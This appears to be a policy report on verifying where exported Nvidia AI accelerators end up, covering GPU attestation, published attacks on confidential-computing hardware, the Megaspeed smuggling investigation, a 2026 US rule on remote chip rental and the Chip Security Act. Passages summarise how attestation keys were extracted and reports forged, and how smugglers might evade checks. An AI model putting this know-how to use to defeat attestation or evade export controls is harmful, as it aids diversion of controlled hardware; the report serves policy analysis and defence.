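1. During manufacture, the chip receives a unique secret number in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can read it.
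2. Nvidia certifies the number as belonging to a genuine GPU. A chain of five certificates links the chip to a root certificate that Nvidia controls.
3. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, and signs its report with that key.
4. The verifier checks the chain against its own copy of the root certificate, so that compromised software on the server can't supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
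5. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with reference values, which also come from Nvidia.

The H100 can therefore already sign such a report, although Fleet Intelligence collects them only from newer generations. A report that passes is true only if four assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Who could break it |
|---|---|
| The secret has never left the chip | Someone with the chip and a good laboratory, or an insider who copied the secret during manufacture |
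| The maker issued the key and certificate honestly | A corrupt employee, a thief of the maker's signing keys, or a government with legal power over the maker |
| The firmware is what the report claims, and does what it should | Someone who steals the firmware signing key or finds a flaw in approved firmware |
| The checking server is sound | Its operator, a hacker, or the government of the country where it stands |

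Outsiders cannot directly check whether a secret key has stayed in its chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but a motivated opponent might think the effort worthwhile. The owner of a smuggled chip can also work on it unobserved for months, which is why Tee and Happel want to replace keys with fingerprints.

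How far a verifier can trust the maker depends partly on who the verifier is. Nvidia supplies the certificates, the revocation service and the reference values, so a verifier who distrusts Nvidia has little left to check a report against. BIS can accept this because Nvidia is a California company over which China has no legal power, although China could still try to recruit an employee of Nvidia or one of its suppliers. A Chinese agency asked to rely on the same reports would have much more reason for concern, because Nvidia is subject to US law.

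Firmware measurements show that the chip is running a version Nvidia approved, but an approved version can have unreported flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, even though they were shown to be up to date.

The server assumption is especially awkward for location checks. Accurate timing requires servers close to the chips, so some servers have to be in countries whose governments can compel the company hosting them.

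### Three findings from autumn 2025

The best public evidence on whether secrets stay inside chips comes from confidential computing, a server processor feature meant to keep a customer's data private even from the company running the machine. The processor isolates the customer's program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs an attestation to prove it. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV. Nvidia's version for GPUs works only alongside one of these processors.

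In September and October 2025, researchers announced three attacks that defeat this protection with physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and TEE.fail.

| | Equipment cost | Access needed | Systems affected | GPU attestation |
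|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with older memory | No effect reported |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX with older memory | No effect reported |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV with current memory | Defeated |

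In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took attestation keys from Intel machines that the official status check rated fully trusted and up to date. With those keys they could sign false reports that looked genuine. They report that earlier research had put equipment of this kind at about $170,000, but say hobbyists could build theirs from second-hand parts.

Researchers who had extracted keys from an Intel processor ran GPU workloads with no protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They presented a report with a real signature from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not need to break into the GPU. The processor was supposed to guarantee that the GPU belonged to the machine presenting the report, but that guarantee was worthless once its keys had been taken.

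An auditor who counts accelerators through attestation reports can receive a genuine report from a GPU on behalf of a machine that doesn't contain it. A location check that uses only the GPU's own key and a timer does not rely on the processor's guarantee, so TEE.fail does not directly defeat it. None of the three findings shows that anyone has extracted a device key from an Nvidia accelerator.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct the weakness in current processors with an update, so the weakness will remain until those processors are replaced. Software flaws are easier to fix. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five vulnerabilities, one of which would have let the operator of a machine take over a customer's protected area completely. Intel sent customers fixes for all five between September and December 2025.

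KU Leuven says Battering RAM also leaves no trace, and names datacentre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker might get access. An inspector who arrives a month later would find an ordinary server, so she would need other evidence that nobody had opened it, such as a seal or one of the proposed enclosures.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is mildly reassuring, but the attack leaves no trace, so careful use of it would not show up in such reports.

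### Who is responsible for the server room

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies responded the same way to the two earlier findings, according to SecurityWeek.

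Nvidia promises more protection against physical attacks than Intel or AMD does. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the design covers, including eavesdropping devices on the connections to memory and between processor and GPU. Only "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the inside, which they note would very probably ruin the chip. However, Nvidia's white paper relies on Intel or AMD to protect the processor's memory, and neither company promises to protect it against basic physical attacks.

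Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to address, since its purpose is to protect customers from whoever runs the machine. The makers answer that their server products assume the datacentre's operator looks after physical security. That assumption is reasonable for a bank renting capacity from a large cloud company, because the company's guards keep thieves away from the servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) builds on this assumption by having an organisation vouch for its own machines.

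Guards don't help when the operator is the suspect. A datacentre in Malaysia that was secretly passing accelerators to China would hold the keys to the building, control the operating system and employ the maintenance staff. Research on attesting AI models often leaves this situation out as well. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, describes a scheme for proving properties of a model but excludes physical attacks such as swapping one GPU for another, so it doesn't cover a smuggler who removes accelerators from a server and puts something else in their place.

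Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun responding to TEE.fail by checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. These services use location to support their trust in attestation, whereas export control would use attestation to establish location, so the reasoning is circular. Breaking the circle requires other evidence of location, most obviously from a site visit to confirm that a particular machine signs with a particular key. The visit gives later reports a starting point that does not come from the owner.

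### The record of security features in AI chips

The most thorough assessment of chip security for this purpose predates the memory attacks. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on published work and 18 expert interviews to consider how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Their plan has six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance without the others: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They judged that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust.

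In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified Intel security module. Secure boot, which should stop a device from running unapproved firmware, has failed in products from Apple, Nvidia, SpaceX and Android phone makers. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Some defenses have improved. Breaking into an up-to-date iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but no publicly known method works today.

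Chipmakers seldom pay outsiders to attack their products. Academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to do so, and Nvidia stated that it "does not currently have a bug bounty program" to reward people who report flaws. Companies that do offer rewards rarely pay more than $100,000, even for the worst hardware flaws. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, which Baker and colleagues read as a sign of little outside testing. The closed design of Nvidia's GPUs makes such testing harder. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the system before they could find that some control messages sent to the H100 were only partly protected.

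Commercial pressure also works against chip security. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security, and fixing a flaw can delay a release. Several interviewees favoured a separate region of the chip used only for security, which would be simpler to protect. Nvidia's GPUs have a security processor, but its role is broader. Even a dedicated region would not guarantee security. One expert said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained.

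Some difficulties would remain even with better engineering. The verifier may not trust the companies that design and make the chips, and the other side controls the buildings where the chips operate. A hardware flaw found after manufacture usually can't be repaired. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of datacentre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

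They allow that existing features might turn out to be secure enough. They also had a harder task in mind than tracking exports, because their verifier wants a complete account of what thousands of chips have computed. They expect complicated mechanisms to be the most likely to contain serious flaws. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number promptly, so much less can go wrong, although it still depends on the secret staying in the chip.

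### What a state adds

Another RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), grades attackers by the resources behind an operation:

| Category | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
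| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

An amateur could afford the equipment for all three 2025 findings. Experienced academics took far longer than several days to develop the findings, but the published results make the work easier for others.

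RAND designed the scale for thieves trying to steal a model from a company that is defending it. Unlike those thieves, an owner who wants to deceive an inspector already has the hardware, so some of the differences between the middle and the top of the scale are irrelevant here. A smuggling group at OC3 might manage any attack that needs only skill and a server.

A state's extra capabilities mostly help it get around the other three assumptions. Attackers in RAND's two highest categories have legal cover and can intercept communications, and OC5 also assumes expertise years ahead of public research. A state can place or recruit people at a chipmaker, a packaging plant or the company that runs the checking servers. It can also find a flaw in approved firmware and keep it secret for years, whereas academics publish what they find.

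A government that badly wanted the chips could pay for an attempt to attack them. An OC4 budget of $10 million, spread over the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case that Grunewald and Fist retell, would come to roughly $4,200 per chip, or 8 percent of the price. A $1 billion programme spread over the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025 would cost about $3,600 per chip. Neither figure indicates whether the attack would succeed.

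### Typewriters and routers

Governments have tampered with equipment and hidden the tampering well. In 1984, after an allied government warned that it had found a bug in its own equipment, the US National Security Agency (NSA) replaced the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment home for examination. Technicians on the project, code-named GUNMAN, X-rayed the machines and found devices in IBM typewriters that captured what people typed and transmitted it by radio. They eventually identified 16 bugged typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad.

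*Learning from the Enemy*, Sharon Maneki's official history of the project, dates the earliest devices to 1976. Soviet agents probably installed them while customs officials had the machines. The agents could also switch the devices off remotely when they expected American security inspectors, which helps explain how the bugs survived for up to eight years in a regularly searched building. The NSA found the bugs by taking the equipment out of Soviet reach and examining it in its own laboratory.

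The United States has also tampered with hardware in transit. *No Place to Hide* (2014), by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, includes a 2010 NSA document that describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign targets. Staff installed devices that gave the agency remote access, repacked the equipment and sent it on. An accompanying photograph shows them opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to complain that such practices would damage confidence in American technology.

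Both governments wanted to spy on the people who used the equipment, so neither operation involved a false location or a key taken from a chip. The operations do show that an intelligence service can get hold of goods in transit, alter them, return them in convincing packaging and escape notice for years, even when the target expects to be spied on. Attestation would help against some of this, because an accelerator has its key before it leaves the factory, and a substitute chip would not have that key. But the GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware, not every component in the server around it.

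The 2014 disclosure also gives Chinese officials a documented reason to doubt American assurances about hardware. Nvidia's denial that its chips contain back doors covers only what Nvidia does, but the equipment in Greenwald's document was tampered with after it left its manufacturers.

### Forging one report or thousands

Supporters of location checks generally concede that a determined opponent could defeat one, but argue that even an imperfect check raises the opponent's risk of getting caught. The strength of this argument depends on how many reports the opponent has to forge and how many resources each forgery takes.

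A single forged report is enough in some settings. The blockchain services that Chuang and colleagues examined often admit any machine that presents a trusted attestation, regardless of its location or owner. An attacker can then use one stolen key to forge reports for any number of machines, and a single false member may be able to read everybody's secrets. Export control can be stricter, because the verifier can hold a list of chips and expect a reply from each one. A key stolen from one accelerator can sign reports only for that accelerator, so hiding 2,400 missing chips would take 2,400 keys. A key that turned up in two places would attract attention.

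The work needed to extract each key then becomes decisive, and no published work gives a figure for Nvidia's accelerators. If each key took a specialist one working day, 2,400 would take about ten person-years, which would be hard for a smuggling ring to staff but not for a state. If each took an hour, one person could finish in about 15 months. Damage to the chip also matters, since the smuggler wants a working accelerator as well as its identity. A method that ruined half the chips would double the cost of each working one.

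Petrie and Aarne also distinguish between invasive attacks, which require opening each device, and non-invasive ones, which can spread across a fleet with little extra effort. They want hardware that is secure against non-invasive attacks and at least resistant to invasive ones. Attacks that use a firmware flaw, a signing key stolen from the manufacturer or control of the checking server would all scale, because forging a second report would take almost no extra effort. A state is also best equipped for these routes. The arithmetic about thousands of keys is reassuring only if an opponent has to attack the chips one by one.

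Partial success at forging does less for the smuggler than one might expect. In the earlier example of 1,000 smuggled accelerators and 4,000 innocently offline ones, an inspector needed 14 random picks from the silent chips for a 95 percent chance of choosing a smuggled one. Suppose the smugglers can now forge replies for some of the missing chips:

| Missing chips with forged replies | Missing chips among the silent ones | Picks needed |
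|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 5,000 | 14 |
| Half | 500 of 4,500 | 26 |
| 90 percent | 100 of 4,100 | 122 |
| All | 0 of 4,000 | 299, from the full list |

Even with 90 percent of the replies forged, the check cuts the inspector's work by more than half compared with picking chips from the full list. It becomes useless only when nearly all the replies are forged, and it may then do harm, because officials who believe the replies might stop inspecting. The 299 visits remain a safeguard only if BIS keeps choosing some chips at random, including ones that reply on time.

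Instead of forging replies, a state could also let the chips stop replying. If the registered buyer is a shell company that cost a few thousand dollars, a smuggler or a state can abandon it when the questions begin. Nobody would spend $4,000 a chip on forgery to protect it. A state would have most reason to forge replies for a large rental company with years of honest business and a steady allocation of new accelerators, which is also the kind of customer an inspector is inclined to trust.

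Nvidia's options after a forgery depend on how many chips are compromised. If a single chip's secret leaks, Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate, and every verifier that consults the revocation service will reject its later reports. If a flaw exposes the secrets of a whole generation of chips, revoking their certificates would also invalidate reports from every honest owner. BIS would then have to choose between accepting reports it could no longer trust and sending people to inspect the chips.

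## Megaspeed and the problem of checking who rents the chips

A chip rental company has an ordinary business reason to hold thousands of accelerators, and its tenants can work from almost any country. Investigators who suspect such a company of smuggling must check whether its chips are still in its datacenters. Since November 2026 they may also need to know who is using the chips, which seals and timed replies cannot show. Both problems arise with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia audited.

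### What Megaspeed bought

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, which split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, had bought Nvidia chips for datacenters in Malaysia and Indonesia. The datacenters appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was legal at the time. Evertiq's *USA bekräftar brottsutredning mot Megaspeed* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, that would buy 96,000 to 192,000 accelerators, which would draw roughly 120 to 340 megawatts before cooling and need at least one very large datacenter, perhaps several.

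The $4.8 billion purchase figure also gives a rough check on the allegation that a Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If Megaspeed bought them all for that amount, the average price was $20,000 per chip, which is less than other cases imply. Some of the chips may have been cheaper models or bought by other companies, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Much of the hardware probably came from server makers, Nvidia's usual direct customers. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A Singapore address on the invoices would not have stood out. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) notes that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent.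 Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

### Visits and investigations

On 17 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce had opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers made an in-person end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

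The two departments did not disclose what the agents found. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) places the check in Singapore, but the servers that Singapore's police were investigating had gone on to Malaysia. If the check was in Singapore, the agents could have questioned managers and read records, but not counted those servers.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published a week before the joint statement, that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports they meant. Commerce may have stopped because it handed the case to prosecutors, but it is unclear whether the lawyer's intervention played a part.

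In a separate investigation that began in February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers looked into whether Megaspeed and several other companies had made false statements when buying servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone to another country. In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given them false information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a warning, and Singapore barred her from returning.

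That conclusion is discouraging for anyone who has to check a cloud company's customers. A manager misled the police about who controlled the business even though they had the power to compel answers, which a provider checking a new tenant lacks.

In October 2025, Nvidia told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and confirmed that its GPUs were where they should be. However, in its audit, Nvidia initially could not find about 111,000 H100-equivalents, most of which it says it has since located. Both accounts could be true, because a visit to a few sites shows only what is there, while an audit compares all the chips a customer bought with those the auditor can find.

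Nvidia's assurances have also lost some credibility. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with one of Megaspeed's most senior executives, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he regretfully believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

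Megaspeed said on 12 November that it took its export obligations very seriously and had cooperated with the American authorities. It has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. This could settle whether the chips are missing if the firm checks each one against sellers' records, but Megaspeed is paying for the work. By 8 December prosecutors had charged one man with diverting servers partly on Megaspeed's behalf, but had announced no charges against the company.

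### Renting without moving a chip

To train a model on rented machines, a tenant logs in remotely, copies its data and programs to the datacenter, runs them and copies back the finished weights. The weights are small enough to send over an ordinary network connection. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each could be sent in about an hour and a half at one gigabit per second. The accelerators never move, so they would pass any location check.

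*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a BIS opinion, issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside US export regulations. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that providers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

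In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had rented about 2,300 Blackwell accelerators in a Jakarta datacenter. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips, in 32 server racks, for about $100 million. Aivres, an American server maker, sold them. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, holds a stake in Aivres. The arrangement appears to have complied with the rules at the time.

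The Malaysian case that Grunewald and Fist retell involved almost the same number of chips, and the intended user was also Chinese. But the Malaysian chips went on to China, which is diversion, while INF Tech's stayed in Indonesia with a real owner. An inspector could have told the two cases apart by counting the machines a few months after delivery.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

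### Earlier attempts to regulate it

The Commerce Department had been working on the problem for several years. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. A year later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

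The same rule gave cloud companies guidance on warning signs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a "red flag" for providers in the United States that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then transfer the weights to it. This covered only a narrow group of customers, which did not include a Chinese company renting from a Malaysian provider.

The United States has begun allowing H200 sales to China, but a rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to screen Chinese customers on behalf of the US government, and BIS needs the Chinese Commerce Ministry's cooperation to check whether it does.

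The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware over the internet. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill passed the House partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's legal authority.

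### The rule of November 2026

BIS therefore restricted the supply of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who knows that a datacenter will use advanced accelerators to give certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power needs a licence to export or re-export them, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The restriction covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if their ultimate parent company is in one of these places, so INF Tech could not have avoided the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

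The rule covers direct and indirect access, as well as changes of use. A datacenter operator that bought its chips for Indonesian customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to ask. A provider that avoids finding out who owns its largest tenant therefore takes a legal risk.

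| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for datacenters already above the limit to obtain a licence |

A datacenter that misses the February deadline and continues the service faces "future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that wants next year's accelerators, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements.

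Datacenters, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct and indirect ownership by people in the covered countries. Export records must be kept for the usual five years, so BIS can examine them later, and BIS can attach further reporting conditions to a licence. Exporters that use the exemption for American companies in the five new licensing countries, such as Malaysia, must also report to BIS. But a provider that believes it is below the limit and files no application would come to BIS's attention only through a tip, an end-use check or another investigation.

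The rule's legal basis may be vulnerable because the restriction applies to moving hardware, not renting it. Nvidia has urged Congress to pass a law authorising it, according to Martin. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Providers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object.

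### Twelve million points in GPUs

The rule sets the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The limit is equivalent to about 758 H200s. The other figures in the table come from Nvidia's approximate published speeds.

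| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 25 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 | 11 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would come to at least 83 million points, about seven times the limit. Because the limit is fixed in points, a Chinese company can rent fewer chips of each new generation without a licence.

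Even so, a tenant just below the limit could do a lot of computing. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. The limit applies to the capacity a tenant has at any one time, not its total hours, so it would slow such a project without preventing it.

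Providers can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts together "linked" datacenters, meaning sites that share workloads and data over a network as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about a site with several unrelated Chinese tenants. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each tenant has its own limit, a provider with ten Chinese tenants could supply ten times as much computing power as it could under a shared limit.

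### What a tenant audit can examine

A provider, or an outside auditor working with its records, can check a tenant without looking at its work:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | The tenant's name, the number of chips and the rental period | Whether the tenant passes capacity on to others |
| Company registers | Directors, shareholders and registered address | Who is behind a stand-in director or an offshore parent |
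| Payments | Which account pays, and how much | Where the money came from originally |
| Usage volume | How many chips the tenant can use, and when | What the chips are computing |
| Access logs | Accounts, login times and network addresses | Who is using an account, and from where |

The records are strongest on volume. A provider has to know how many accelerators each tenant holds to bill them, so it can easily compare a known Chinese tenant's capacity with 12 million points. An auditor can check the provider's figures against the datacenter's total stock and power use. For example, if a site has 5,000 accelerators and contracts for only 3,000 but draws nearly full power, someone is using the other 2,000.

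Payments can reveal that a tenant is misrepresenting itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, so 200 of them would cost about $1 million a month. A company with no products, few employees and no obvious investors would struggle to explain how it paid that much, and a provider that accepted the money without asking could not easily claim ignorance.

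It is much harder for the provider to establish what the tenant computes. Many customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider sees the power draw and the volume of network traffic but not the programs or the data. Long periods of steady, heavy use across many connected chips suggest training, but they do not identify the model or its purpose. To learn more, the provider would have to read its customers' files, which could include medical records or trade secrets. Few customers would accept that, and some pay for confidential computing to prevent it.

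This matters because one exemption in the rule depends on use. No licence is required for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of accelerators for that purpose. If it also trained a language model on them, the provider's bill would look the same. The provider could ask the customer for a contractual promise, or for a description of the software to compare with the power and traffic records. Neither would be as reliable as counting chips.

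### Resellers and shell tenants

A chip's owner often rents to another cloud company, which resells the capacity in smaller pieces, so the owner's records name only the reseller. In principle the rule covers such indirect access, but to comply the owner needs the reseller's customer list, which the reseller may regard as its most valuable secret. Each extra reseller is also another company that might be careless or dishonest.

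In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had carried suitcases of hard drives to a Malaysian datacenter, where the company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The company had first signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny in Singapore increased, the datacenter asked for a Malaysian customer, so the company set up a Malaysian firm with three local directors and an offshore parent. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster came to about 38 million points, three times the present limit.

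The Malaysian register would have shown a genuine company with Malaysian directors, and only the offshore parent would have prompted further questions. The datacenter's staff, however, met the customer's engineers. The best evidence about a tenant's identity may come from technicians and sales staff, who know who negotiated the contract and who calls when a server fails. An audit that includes interviews is therefore more useful than one that covers only documents, provided staff are willing to talk.

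A government has better options than a smuggler here as well. It can fund a company abroad with real offices and customers, and wait years before using it for anything sensitive. A provider's compliance team would be unlikely to recognise such a tenant, and even a foreign police force might struggle without help from an intelligence agency. However, the rule's limit makes this expensive to scale up. If each front company has to stay at 200 B300s to avoid attention, a government that wanted 10,000 would need 50 companies, and investigators who found one might trace the others through shared staff or bank accounts.

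### Nvidia's customer lists

Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 9 November 2026) reported that Nvidia wanted at least 51 percent of its overseas cloud partners' business to come from customers outside China. The rule is far stricter for large providers. A neocloud with 10,000 B300s could have rented almost 5,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's policy, but the rule requires a licence to rent them more than about 200 if BIS adds the tenants together.

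After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Faisal, citing CNBC, reports that some distributors went further and told neoclouds they would supply no Nvidia chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies.

Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to give it a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. Martin reports that Nvidia is also setting up a team to test the national security risk of its products, services and customers.

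Nvidia could compare the providers' lists to find tenants that rent from several of them. If a small company in Kuala Lumpur rents 150 B300s from each of six neoclouds, each provider sees a customer below the limit, while Nvidia would see 900 chips. BIS might not combine these rentals under its rule if the datacenters are not linked, but the pattern would be a good reason to ask who owns the company. The comparison works only if the tenant uses the same name each time or if Nvidia also collects ownership details.

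Relying on Nvidia has drawbacks. The lists would show it details of its customers' businesses, including those of tenants that may be considering a competitor's chips. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the companies it would be checking, because its potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds total up to $32 billion. A neocloud could submit a false or incomplete list, and Nvidia has not said whether anyone will check the lists against contracts, payments or usage records. BIS would have to request the lists, as it requested the Megaspeed sales records in 2025.

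### Chips that lose their tenants

Closing the rental route may push more hardware into the trade that inspectors and trackers are supposed to catch. Since BIS announced the rule, owners have put up for resale thousands of B300s they had bought for datacenters with Chinese tenants, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The article also reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he sells to Russians and Iranians.

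Most of these sales may be legal, since demand for the chips is strong elsewhere. But the checks on a second-hand B300 were made on its first owner, and its next buyer may be a company that neither Nvidia nor the server maker has examined. In the five countries that now need a licence, a resale to another local company generally needs one too. Rental prices for B300s fell by about 7 percent in the month to late November, while Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million and rising. Owners who lose their Chinese tenants therefore have a growing financial reason to sell the machines to buyers in China.

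## The Chip Security Act and what the law would accept as proof

U.S. law does not yet generally require exporters to check where an accelerator is after delivery. BIS inspects when it chooses to, and Nvidia's location requirement for neoclouds is a company policy it can change. The Chip Security Act would put such a requirement into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version.

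### How the requirement loosened

The bill applies to accelerators and the servers that contain them. The original text defined them by the same classification numbers as the export controls, 3A090 and 4A090, plus a few related ones. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every such product. Later drafts gave Commerce more time and changed what it had to require:

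| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" |
| August 2025 amendment | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | A mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether the chip has illegally gone to "destinations of concern" |

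The August wording comes from an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the March version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises. An amendment that Huizenga prepared in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) kept the one-year deadline and nearly the same wording.

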